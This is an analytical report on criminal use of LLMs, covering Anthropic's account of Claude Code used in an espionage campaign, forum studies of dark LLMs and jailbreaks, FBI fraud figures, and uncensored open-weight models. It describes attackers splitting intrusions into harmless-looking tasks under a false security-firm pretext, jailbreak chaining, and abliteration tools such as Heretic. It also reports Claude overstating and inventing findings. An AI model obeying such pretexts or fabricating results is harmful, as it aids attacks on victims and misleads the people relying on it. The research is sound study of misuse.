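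### The espionage campaign that used Claude

The most detailed claims about criminal use come from AI developers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the best-known example. In September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state.

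The attackers chose the targets and built a system that divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They also told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defences, a claim a chatbot cannot check. Claude then mapped networks, wrote code to exploit security holes, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found, while people approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and estimated Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

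Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's disclosure. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling it a "marketing stunt". The more substantial complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. Other organisations use these to check whether the same group has attacked them, as the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains. The US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners had recently published detailed indicators for other Chinese espionage.

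Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with partners, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Private sharing may have protected some potential victims, but it did not let the public or most researchers check the company's claims.

Anthropic based its estimate of 80 to 90 per cent on the pace and volume of activity during the attacks, so the figure leaves out the work of building the system, which Klein said was the hardest part and was done by people. A person's decision can also be an important part of an attack even if Claude makes thousands of requests in the time it takes. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, pointed out that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have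 done as well.

Anthropic included facts that weakened its own story. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The day after publication, the company also corrected its summary of the campaign, changing the request rate from thousands per second to often several per second. It is reasonable to believe the campaign happened, because Anthropic had the logs and described them in specific terms, but how far Claude ran it without help is much less certain.

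### Misuse reports since then

Anthropic's September 2026 report addresses some of these criticisms. It covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, gives indicators of compromise for several cases, and includes more detail about victims. In one case, a French-speaking activist broke into a platform for managing political campaigns and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions. In another, a Russian espionage group tampered with hotel wifi to infect guests' devices. Microsoft had described the same method in July, so readers can compare Anthropic's account with a source outside its own logs.

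Anthropic also separates what it observed from what the attackers claimed. For example, it says one group claimed it could remotely control the charging of electric cars in people's homes. It includes failures too, such as a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model without success.

Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse" because it chose the most notable and novel ones. They can show that a kind of misuse has happened, but not how often. Anthropic still draws a general conclusion from them, that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. It defines uplift as how much more harm is done with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an attack. But nobody ran the same attacks without Claude, so the comparison depends on Anthropic's judgement of what the attackers could otherwise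 have done.

Anthropic found no misuse of its more powerful Fable and Mythos models in the cases it covered, except for one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities. Better safeguards may well explain this, but the company can only report the misuse it detects, and it has an obvious interest in this result.

Google both runs Gemini and investigates malware, so it could see PROMPTFLUX's requests as well as its code. Group-IB also describes an analysis of attempts to misuse Gemini, in which attackers tried widely available jailbreaks and largely failed. Such results are valuable because reports otherwise concentrate on successes. They are also relevant to the defenders of jailbreaking, since they suggest that a published jailbreak may be less useful to criminals than its popularity implies, at least once the developer has seen it.

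### Four questions to ask

A reader can judge most reports on criminal AI by asking four questions:

- **Where do the data come from?** A forum, a malware sample, a developer's logs and a victim's network support different conclusions. It also matters whether anyone outside the organisation can check them.
- **What is the denominator?** A percentage increase needs its starting number, and a count of posts, accounts or attacks needs a total to compare it with.
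- **Is this use or advertising?** An offer for sale, a question from a curious forum member and an attack are three different things.
- **Did anyone find harm, or only infer it?** A named or counted victim is much stronger evidence than a warning about what a tool could do.

The threat intelligence company KELA found a 219 per cent rise in mentions of malicious AI tools and tactics during 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Dark Web Mentions of Malicious AI Tools Spike 200%*. The data came from criminal forums. The percentage means little without the original number, and a mention doesn't show that anyone used the tools or was harmed by them. *Dark AI* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, claims that targeted attacks assisted by AI rose by 93 per cent in 2025. This would matter more if true, because it concerns attacks rather than mentions. But a reader would need to know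 how many attacks there were and how BI.ZONE established that AI had helped with each one, because a phishing email seldom contains proof of who or what wrote it.

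## Have these services made offenders more capable?

An offender who gets an LLM to write a phishing email may gain nothing from it, because ready-made phishing emails have circulated on criminal forums for years. The relevant measure is uplift, or how much a tool adds to what offenders could already do. Lin and colleagues tested nine dark LLMs but could not measure uplift, because they did not track whether customers went on to commit crimes they would otherwise have botched or never tried.

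*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), by three researchers at British universities, examines what people on cybercrime forums wrote about AI and how they used it from the release of ChatGPT to July 2026.

### How the study worked

CrimeBB, an archive kept by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, holds more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels, going back more than 15 years. Hughes and colleagues searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept every thread that contained one. They discarded threads that started before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. Many had little to do with AI, because a single post containing the word "model" was enough to include the whole thread.

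The researchers ran a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar content, and judged 11 of the resulting 122 topics to be about AI. None of the 11 had more than 100 threads in a month. The true numbers are probably higher, because when the researchers checked the model against six forum sections devoted to AI, it had not assigned 43.7 per cent of the threads to any topic.

Counting threads can't show whether a tool worked, so two of the researchers also read about 3,200 of them and sorted what they found into themes. They chose 300 at random and another 300 spread across the topics. An LLM running on their own computers selected the remaining 2,600 or so as relevant to AI-assisted programming, and was right about four times in five. Programming with AI therefore takes up a much larger share of the sample than of the forums. This should have made it easier to find criminals who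 had benefited from such programming, so it is more convincing that the researchers found few. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The University of Edinburgh's press release on the study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, puts the dataset at 100 million posts. That figure covers the whole archive, but the main conclusions rest on the much smaller number of threads that people read.

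The study's title names two hypothetical futures, which the researchers use as upper and lower limits on how much AI might change cybercrime. In the first, "Stand-Alone Complex", one person can buy a "crime gang in a box", a set of AI agents that do most of the work of an existing criminal business. The name comes from the Japanese animated series *Ghost in the Shell*. In the second, "Vibercrime", beginners make crude tools of their own and experts work somewhat faster, but the criminal economy keeps its present structure. That name comes from "vibe coding", which means having an AI write a program from a description in everyday language, with little attention to the code.

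### Much curiosity about dark LLMs, little success

Until late 2024, developers advertised dark LLMs on most of the major forums in the archive. Forum users asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, and pasted in conversations to show that a chatbot would discuss illegal subjects, usually in very general terms. They seldom discussed using the products for anything. Fewer than 25 threads mentioned WormGPT at any one time. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone had successfully used a dark LLM to learn to hack or to build working tools. Users who tried one for programming reported that it needed a lot of expert guidance to produce usable code.

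Someone who claimed to have developed one of these products more or less agreed. In a post from the second quarter of 2024, this person complained about the media coverage, called the product "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT", and wrote that anyone could do as well or better with a well-known jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues altered all their quotations to protect the people who wrote them, so the wording may not be exact. They also removed the product's name, but the post mentions GPT-J 6B, the model reportedly behind the original WormGPT. A seller who was getting unwelcome attention had reason to play the product down, but the admission fits what investigators found when they examined other services.

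Beginners had little use for a dark LLM partly because they could already download working attack scripts from the forums, without having to write or test any code. The scripts' makers often give them away once they have become less effective. Beginners also come to forums for company and reputation, which a chatbot can't give them. Hughes and colleagues think that much of the talk about dark LLMs was a way for newcomers to play at being hackers together.

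The study by Dupont and colleagues, which covers 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors in 163 threads, provides a partial check on these findings. It is the same study that Help Net Security reported and that Hughes and colleagues cite as an analysis of 160 threads. Hughes and colleagues do not name their forums, so the two collections may overlap. But Dupont's team also had access to forums that admit members by invitation or after strict vetting, and they rated about a third of the conversations as technically expert.

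Those more skilled criminals were also unimpressed. Dupont and colleagues found 27 criminal AI products mentioned across 50 threads, 21 of them only once or twice. WormGPT appeared in the most threads, 13. Some members dismissed the products as jailbroken versions of ordinary chatbots, and others worried that sellers might have built in a back door to take what customers had stolen. The researchers concluded that in the first half of 2025 criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity".

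Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, counted mentions of AI in nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread between February 2018 and January 2026. They found 1,102 in 373,024 posts and comments, or 0.30 per cent. Names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT came up 109 times, a small number that the researchers describe as a measurable presence for purpose-built criminal AI.

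### Do guardrails slow offenders down?

Early in the period, forum users had some success jailbreaking the leading chatbots. From late 2024 they complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Some switched to open-weight models, where an old jailbreak keeps working, and accepted slower and much weaker results. By the spring of 2026, jailbreaks for the leading models had become elaborate. One user described starting an answer with one company's model and having another company's model continue it.

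The members whom Dupont and colleagues studied also described Claude as resistant and DeepSeek as compliant, and one claimed that Grok 3 would supply a fraud method to anyone who asked. The researchers did not test these claims.

Hughes and colleagues conclude, on economic grounds, that guardrails do good even though people can get round them. A single jailbreak may be enough for someone who wants one phishing email, but a business that sends thousands of messages a day needs a method that keeps working. If the method fails every week, somebody has to find and test a replacement. That takes time and money, and it discourages people from building large operations on a model that may start refusing requests. Novices are worst placed because they rely on jailbreaks that other people have found. The researchers don't expect guardrails to stop a determined and skilled attacker.

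This counts against Pliny's description of guardrails as "security theater". Pliny has also said that many published techniques still work after a year, and both accounts could be true. A skilled jailbreaker can adapt an old technique to a new model, while a beginner who pastes in someone else's prompt gives up when it fails. Nobody has measured how many offenders gave up altogether. Forum complaints show that guardrails annoyed people, but some of those people may soon have found another model.

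The finding about guardrails is also hard to reconcile with the finding about dark LLMs. If beginners got so little from chatbots that refused nothing, refusals can't have been preventing them from doing much. This is probably true of technical hacking in 2023 and 2024, when the models were poor at it. Guardrails could prevent more where a model could already do the whole job, as with pictures. In 2023 one forum seller charged a dollar for each fake nude picture of a real woman. Hughes and colleagues infer that guardrails kept most customers from making such pictures themselves. The low price suggests that this obstacle was fairly small, but it disappeared for many people in early 2026, when Grok's image generator produced sexualised pictures of real people with very few restrictions. By the same reasoning, guardrails against hacking matter more as models get better at hacking.

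### Where AI did help

Forum users did better with mainstream AI, mostly in tedious schemes they had already automated. Some run websites only to attract visitors from search engines and show them adverts. An LLM can turn a copied list of local doctors into hundreds of pages of readable sentences, so the search engine is less likely to mark the site down as empty. Others had ChatGPT write e-books for sale. People who run networks of fake social media accounts used LLMs to make the posts more varied and human, which makes the accounts harder for platforms to detect. Hughes and colleagues consider this kind of disguise one of the more important gains. They also saw early attempts to plant material online so that chatbots would recommend a particular business.

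Romance fraudsters also made real use of AI. In a related trade, which forum members call "eWhoring", someone poses as another person to sell sexual chat and pictures. Some users generated messages and images to deal with more people at once, while others used the same tools to make a smaller number of deceptions more convincing. One described answering messages in real time in a cloned voice and occasionally making deepfake video calls to customers who wanted proof. Users also discussed using AI to get past identity checks on social media sites.

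Even these schemes took a lot of work and often earned users no more than a few hundred dollars a week. Users edited the text by hand and introduced automated posts gradually to avoid bans. One member guessed that if 5,000 people on the forum tried to copy a successful AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail. AI was also taking business away from offenders. Google's AI summaries reduced traffic to the advertising sites, and some romance fraudsters thought that potential victims were now talking to chatbots instead. Offenders who earned less from each page or victim responded by producing more, which reduced the returns further for everyone.

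In programming, AI mostly helped people who could already program. ChatGPT wrote one user an email-sorting script that worked first time, after ten scripts from the internet had failed. Others warned that a person who doesn't understand the code can't tell which part has broken or even ask the chatbot to fix it. Most of the success stories came from users' legitimate jobs or hobbies. When one member explained how to use DeepSeek to hide malware from antivirus software, another replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a security analyst would only need to work an hour a day. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a forum user discovering a new security hole with an LLM, though this doesn't show that the models are incapable of it.

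### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. About 98,000 of these had accumulated over the first three years, and another 77,000 over the next seven months. This suggests that people were discussing AI much more, although the archive's coverage may also have changed. The researchers read 575 threads from the enlarged collection, so their account of 2026 is less detailed than their account of earlier years.

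From January, forum users adopted Claude for programming on a large scale, as ordinary software companies were doing. They used it mainly for the routine code that an illegal business needs, much like a legal one, and less for malware. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and more experienced users complained about AI-written projects that had become impossible to maintain. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, took over some dull administrative work and helped run bots.

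These tools did not make most users noticeably richer. Many announced that they had finished a program with AI, then complained that nobody would pay for it. Prices for custom software fell, and freelance work dried up. Sellers also tried to defraud offenders who wanted the new tools by offering fake access to Claude. Hughes and colleagues describe AI programming as the new baseline, meaning that offenders without it may fall behind but those with it have no advantage over competitors. Victims can still be worse off, because tools that give offenders no advantage over each other can still help them defraud people.

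*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* became less dismissive when it was revised. In the abstract of the earlier, accepted version, the researchers wrote that AI was helping with "trivial forms of fraud", and that even complaints about the vibercriminal might overstate the disruption so far. In the revised abstract they dropped the word "trivial". They now limit their claim of little disruption to the technical side of cybercrime, and say that AI is intensifying and scaling up crime as a service. Their practical advice is still "don't panic".

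They also warn that AI could increase crime even without making offenders more capable. Anxiety about losing programming jobs to AI rose sharply on the forums from the middle of 2025, and some programmers who lose their jobs may turn to fraud.

### Who is missing from the forums

Anyone can join the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, so the study mostly covers low-level offenders. It excludes closed groups and provides little evidence about professional fraud gangs or state hackers. The group that used Claude for espionage in 2025, for example, had no reason to discuss it on a public forum. Some offenders have also moved to Telegram, Discord and YouTube.

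Successful offenders may also keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that when a technique works, somebody usually starts selling it, or selling guides and support for it, and they found no such market for AI hacking tools. This is a good argument about techniques that beginners would pay for, but it is less persuasive for a gang that makes more money by keeping its method secret.

Researchers at Sophos describe a busier market. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, they found that AI hacking tools were increasingly common on underground markets and that one offender was exploring AI to overcome language barriers and reply quickly to victims. Hughes and colleagues looked for tools with a working AI component and found almost none, so the two teams may disagree partly because they had different standards for what counted as a product.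 Sophos was also reporting sellers' claims rather than buyers' results.

### Measured effects on fraud

If AI has helped professional fraudsters, the effect might show in the number of victims or the amount they lose. The FBI began to label complaints as AI-related in 2025. Its complaint centre's annual report for that year was the first with a section on AI, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 of these complaints, about 2 per cent of the total, with losses of $893 million. The table compares the AI-related losses reported to the FBI with all reported losses for some of the main crimes.

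| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All reported losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632.0 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Technical support fraud | $19.5 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $10.3 million | $216 million | 4.8% |
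| Ransomware | $0 | $32 million | 0% |
| All crimes | $893.3 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", because many victims can't tell that AI was involved. That is a fair point, especially for text. The reported loss of zero for ransomware is also unreliable, since victims made 16 AI-related complaints about it and organisations often report an attack without stating a loss. But the total could also be too high, because it covers complaints that contain "AI-related information", which might include a fake investment scheme that merely claimed to trade with AI. And even if a fraudster used AI, the victim might have lost the same money without it.

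The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment fraud shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, but the gap would be the same if AI had played no part in most of the cases.

Total losses give no clear sign of an AI effect either. They rose by 64 per cent in 2021 and 49 per cent in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last month of that period. The increases were smaller in 2024 (33 per cent) and 2025 (about 26 per cent). Losses might have grown more slowly without AI, but these figures can't show that.

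The forum studies hardly cover the offenders who cause the largest losses. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes most of it to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to work on the scams. These organisations already had enough workers to hold long conversations with victims. AI could let them do so with fewer people and in more languages, which would count as uplift even if each conversation were no more persuasive.

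Truong Jack Luu and Binny Samuel also looked for a jump in fraud when ChatGPT was released. In *Unintentional Consequences* (2025), they examined weekly reports of cryptocurrency scams on the website Chainabuse. They used an interrupted time series, a method that projects the trend from before an event and measures how far later figures depart from it. Before the release, the weekly number of reports was growing by about four each week. It jumped by about 722 at the release, and afterwards its weekly growth increased by about ten.

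The jump is statistically strong, but ChatGPT is unlikely to explain it. Fraudsters would have needed time to learn the tool, find victims and take their money, and victims would have needed time to notice and report the fraud, so a gradual rise would be more plausible than an immediate jump. The method also can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other events around the same time, such as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX less than three weeks earlier. The slower growth afterwards is more plausible as an effect of AI, but the evidence for it is much weaker, with a confidence interval from almost nothing to about 20 extra reports a week.

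Dupont and colleagues cite early evidence from the cryptocurrency analysis company Chainalysis that AI tools greatly increase the scale and profitability of online scams. They say more data are needed to tell whether this is true generally or only of a few early adopters. The most profitable gangs are also the most able to afford new tools, so a link between AI use and profit doesn't show which came first.

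*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) judges AI a likely contributor to the worldwide increase in business email compromise attempts, because an LLM can translate an email with correct grammar and adapt it to regional context and tone. A fraudster who could not write convincing Japanese or Dutch can now approach companies in Japan or the Netherlands. Dupont told Help Net Security that he expected fraud to benefit from AI sooner than malware would, because the profits are easier to reach and because organisations increasingly have AI defences while individuals have little such protection.

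Better messages solve only one of a fraudster's problems. Fraud also requires stolen data, false identities and a way to launder the proceeds, and different people often handle each of these. Sundriyal and colleagues found that 71.6 per cent of the users they studied on Dread discussed only one stage of fraud. Of the 1,102 mentions of AI, 682 were in the hacking community. The communities for defrauding banks and laundering money had eight between them, compared with about 50 expected at the average rate. Offenders may use AI at those stages without mentioning it, but there is no sign yet that it has made laundering money easier.

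### Uplift from dark LLMs and from mainstream models

Dark LLMs appear to have made offenders only slightly more capable. Most buyers could have got the same output from a free jailbreak, and beginners often had ready-made scripts that worked better. There are probably exceptions, since hackers have reportedly used MessiahGPT, and a paid service can save customers some trouble. This estimate could go out of date quickly. A wrapper becomes more capable whenever the company behind the underlying model releases a better one, provided the seller can still jailbreak it. Sellers who rely on open-weight models have to wait longer for similar improvements, because those models lag behind the best commercial ones at hacking.

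Mainstream models have helped offenders more than dark LLM services have. They save time for people who can already program, and they let fraudsters produce more text, images and voices in more languages. The gain may be considerable for some state hackers and other capable attackers, judging by the intrusions Anthropic has described. Ordinary fraudsters have also gained, but the size of the gain is unknown, and no study has yet convincingly separated it from the growth in fraud that was already under way.

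Much of this help requires no jailbreak, because a thief's request to fix a script or translate a letter looks like anyone else's. Refusals and jailbreaks matter only when a request's wording reveals its purpose.

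## Who makes and uses uncensored open-weight models?

Anyone who wants a model that seldom refuses can download one free from the hosting site Hugging Face. After researchers demonstrated altered models to members of the US Congress in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles described such software as readily available on "kind of the black market". But NPR pointed out that people get these models from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets. Hartford, Weidmann and many lesser-known hobbyists publish their work openly, and offenders can download the same files.

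Counts of uncensored open-weight models range from about 3,500 to 11,600, mainly because researchers disagree about what makes a model uncensored and whether to count copies separately.

### Three attempts to count them

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study by some of the *Malla* researchers, gives the highest count. Hugging Face had more than 700,000 LLMs by June 2024, and installing one takes at least ten minutes, so the researchers could not test them all. They searched for terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of popular models, added models from a directory and from apps, and ended up with 17,104 candidates.

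They then recorded which earlier models and training texts each candidate came from. They labelled 2,436 models as censored or uncensored, largely from the makers' descriptions, and trained a program to classify the rest. The program could identify uncensored models that their makers had not described as such, for instance from the harmful text used to train them. It classed 11,598 candidates as uncensored, and was right about 99 per cent of the time on labelled models left out of its training. As a further check, the researchers put 55 harmful requests to 106 models. The uncensored models answered without a recognisable refusal 69 per cent of the time, and the censored ones 23 per cent.

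Lin and colleagues call a model uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them. Their most downloaded example is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary release from Mistral that never had safeguards. Another example is GPT-J 6B, the model reportedly behind the original WormGPT. Compressed copies, which store a model's parameters less precisely so that it can run on a less powerful computer, make up about three-quarters of the total.

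Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for 18 markers, including "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay", and found 8,608 repositories by September 2025. A repository is a page that usually offers one model for download. Sokhansanj filtered out programs that do not generate text but did not test whether each remaining model was uncensored. A search for "roleplay" can also find models that nobody has altered.

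The study's best-known finding is that uncensored models complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 18.8 per cent for ordinary models. Those figures come from 20 modified models and five ordinary ones, and the selection favoured large and recent models, so they cannot be generalised to all 8,608. The most compliant modified model answered 96 per cent of the requests and the least compliant answered 35 per cent, a lower rate than one of the ordinary models.

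The journal version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) reports compliance rates of 80.0 per cent for the modified models and 19.2 per cent for the ordinary ones. A change in the AI model used to judge whether each answer complied probably explains much of the difference from the first version's figures. Sokhansanj tested several possible judges against 300 answers classified by a person. The first version's judge matched the person's classifications 89 per cent of the time and its replacement, GPT-5, 99.7 per cent, so the later figures are more reliable.

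Even so, a vague answer counted as compliance, and the rating did not measure whether instructions would work. Some of the 50 prompts concerned material that Chinese regulators restrict, such as content affecting "social stability". A critic of the Chinese government might welcome answers to some of those.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report by the AI security company 10a Labs, separates original models from copies. The company collected 17,727 candidate models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used GPT-5 to classify them. GPT-5 rejected about 30 per cent as false matches, then identified 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies. Most of the rest were merges, which combine the parameters of several models. Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications against human judgements, so its error rate is unknown.

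| Source | What it counted | Up to | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Models without proper safeguards, including ordinary releases and compressed copies | July 2025 | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories that matched search terms such as "uncensored" | September 2025 | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Original models whose makers had deliberately weakened refusal | March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Compressed copies of uncensored models | March 2026 | 8,164 |
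| NPR | Models listed as abliterated on Hugging Face | May 2026 | Over 6,000 |

The last figure was about 600 in 2024. It has probably grown partly through copying, since a compressed copy of an abliterated model usually keeps "abliterated" in its name. Lin and colleagues, who classed such copies as compressed models, found only 548 abliterated models in mid-2025. The tenfold rise is good evidence that these models have become easier to find, but the number of distinct models may have grown more slowly.

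### Makers and copiers

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that had published an original uncensored model, and 61 per cent of them had published only one. The 22 most productive accounts made 31 per cent of the originals.

Heretic, a tool that automates abliteration (editing a model's parameters to suppress refusal), has lowered the skill needed to make an uncensored model. It came out in late 2025, and in November its users made 132 models, more than half of that month's original uncensored models. The number of originals published each month rose from about 89 before its release to about 338 afterwards.

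Heretic is unlikely to explain all of that increase. It accounted for a little over half of the new models, so about 150 a month came from other methods, still well above the earlier average. Some of those may be unlabelled Heretic models, because 21 per cent of all the originals had no information about how their makers had altered them. Heretic's users were also less likely than others to stop after one model, which suggests that the tool made the work easier.

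Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 per cent of the compressed copies. The largest, mradermacher, takes requests from the public and has made 2,905 copies. Another belongs to a student in Cyprus who has converted more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 were uncensored. 10a Labs found no sign that the copiers coordinate with the original makers, and most makers do not copy other people's models.

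Downloads are concentrated too. In Sokhansanj's data, mradermacher alone had 21.5 per cent of them and the top five accounts had 60.6 per cent. The study's abstract mistakenly gives the second figure as the share of the top 5 *per cent* of accounts, which would be about 65 accounts. 10a Labs repeated this mistake and also described the figure as a share of models instead of downloads.

Venice.ai, a company that sells access to both mainstream and uncensored models, commissioned an uncensored model from Hartford, who created the Dolphin family of such models. Volunteers then made 73 more versions of it. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that used either this model or Venice's service, including at least one WormGPT clone.

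### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub for programs that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model, and found 1,643. It classed 411, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, the other 75 per cent as ambiguous, and none as harmless. The malicious group covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that specifically exploits missing guardrails, a definition broad enough to include legal erotica. Only nine of the programs were dedicated malware generators. Another 257 were cybersecurity tools, which both criminals and defenders might use.

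Lin and colleagues reached a much lower figure. Two security professionals read through GitHub projects for a week and found 229 that used uncensored models. They considered 14 of these malicious, about 6 per cent. Eleven of the 14 were for sexual role-play, three were for sexual stories, and none produced malware. One of the role-play projects was a chatbot that its maker trained on Hitler's speeches and that answered almost every racist prompt. The two studies searched at different times and used different definitions, so the difference between their figures doesn't show that malicious programs became more common.

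Many of the labels Lin and colleagues use also need care. They list "NSFW role-play" and "NSFW storytelling" among the four cybercriminal activities they studied, but much of this NSFW ("not safe for work") material is lawful fiction for adults. They confirmed that 52 web apps were running on uncensored models and judged 43 of them to offer a malicious service. Only ten of those offered hacking help or malicious code. They counted the other 33 as malicious because of sexual role-play or stories.

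Muah.AI, an erotic role-play app with more than 14,000 active users, ran on two Dolphin models it had renamed. Some of its users wrote prompts for scenes of child sexual abuse. The company's rules forbid such prompts and it began removing them, but users looked for ways around the rules.

According to 10a Labs, 499 of the GitHub projects, or 30 per cent, used one of Hartford's Dolphin models. One GitHub user had built both a hacking assistant and a malware generator on Dolphin. This links Hartford, a prominent defender of uncensored models, to tools for crime much more closely than anyone has linked Pliny to the sellers of dark LLMs. But it doesn't show that anyone used the malware generator against a victim, or that its author couldn't have chosen another model.

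Dolphin is popular largely because it is easy to install. Ollama, a program for running models on a home computer, offers Dolphin in its standard library, and a developer can add the model to a project with one command. New GitHub projects using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began months before Heretic appeared, so easy installation seems to have mattered more than the number of models available.

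### Evidence of use

There are a few direct signs that offenders want these models. Lin and colleagues searched 16,106 listings from Hack Forums, XSS and BreachForums and found 32 that involved the models they had identified. Twenty advertised products, some of which only claimed to run on such a model. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up a free alternative to services such as WormGPT. Such free alternatives may be one reason that prices at the bottom of the dark LLM market have fallen.

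NPR describes two other cases. In one, a forum member recommended Heretic to the forum user who wanted to make scam calls. The exchange shows that the tool has a reputation among criminals, but not that the user tried it or made a call. In the other, found by the nonprofit Counter Extremism Project, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. Nobody has reported which model it was or whether its answer was accurate, and people in such chat rooms may boast. If the claim is true, the person asked a question that a hosted chatbot would probably have refused to answer and that its operator might have noticed.

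The evidence of legitimate use is also patchy. Security researchers use unrestricted models to study attacks, and Samuel Hunter, the counterterrorism researcher, said police may use them to simulate terrorist plots. The company WhiteRabbitNeo publishes models for offensive cybersecurity and presents them as tools for people who secure software, but Lin and colleagues found its website mentioned on criminal forums.

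Fiction and private conversation are probably much more common uses than any of these. Lin and colleagues examined how makers described their models and found that 3,446 descriptions mentioned sexual role-play and 2,369 mentioned sexual storytelling. Only 413, or fewer than 4 per cent, mentioned offensive cybersecurity. A further 5,056 promised uncensored content without specifying a kind. These figures show what makers thought people would want. They do not measure what people do with the models, since a fraudster can write scam messages with a model intended for novelists.

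### Why downloads do not show how many criminals there are

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, but more than nine in ten of the models had no more than 10,000. Popular ordinary releases raise the average enormously. Seven releases from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI account for about 73 million of the about 179 million downloads that the average implies.

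The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's narrower collection had 43.1 million downloads in total, or about 5,500 for each repository with a published figure. Interest in uncensored models is therefore substantial, but the total is only slightly higher than the 38.4 million downloads that one popular mainstream model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had at the time.

Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. Hugging Face does not publish figures for individual users, and the same user may download a model again for each new computer or rented server. A hobbyist whose server fetches a fresh copy every day for a year would add 365 to the count, while a fraudster who downloads the model once and uses it to write 10,000 messages would add only one. Copies that people get from Ollama or from each other don't appear in Hugging Face's figures.

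Even an accurate count of users would not show what share of them are criminals, because the models run on users' own machines, where nobody else can see the prompts, and it is seldom clear which model was used in a crime. Nobody can therefore tell from download figures whether one user in ten or one in 100,000 is a criminal. The same lack of data weakens any claim by defenders that misuse is negligible.

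### What hosts and developers can do

Hugging Face has a content policy and can delete models, but according to Lin and colleagues it acts on user reports instead of looking for violations itself. Of the 11,598 models in their study, 16.52 per cent had a "Not-For-All-Audience" label, which the researchers treat as a sign that the host had flagged them. The label warns visitors about a model but leaves it available. The 11,598 include ordinary releases that Hugging Face has little reason to flag, so the low share does not necessarily indicate neglect.

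Some developers require people to log in or get approval before downloading their models. But as *Uncensored AI in the Wild* points out, an approved user can upload a copy that others can download without logging in. Licences haven't been very effective either. Lin and colleagues found that 25 of the 52 web apps they studied made commercial use of models whose licences forbid it.

Deleting an uncensored model often leaves copies available. 10a Labs calculated that original models have an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, usually on other people's accounts. Lin and colleagues found that 3,826 of the models they studied, a third of the total, were also on at least one of five other hosting sites. They reported their findings to the sites, and two promised to improve their services.

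Hugging Face could have more effect by acting against the few accounts that make most of the copies. One of the top three, Triangle104, disappeared from the site with its 936 compressed models after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account, but reports that further copies survive elsewhere. Closing such accounts can also remove ordinary models. Closing the account of the student in Cyprus, for example, would remove tens of thousands of them along with 364 uncensored ones.

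One way developers can make a model safer before publishing it is unlearning, which trains the model to lose dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training text works better, because someone who removes the model's refusals cannot recover knowledge it never learned.

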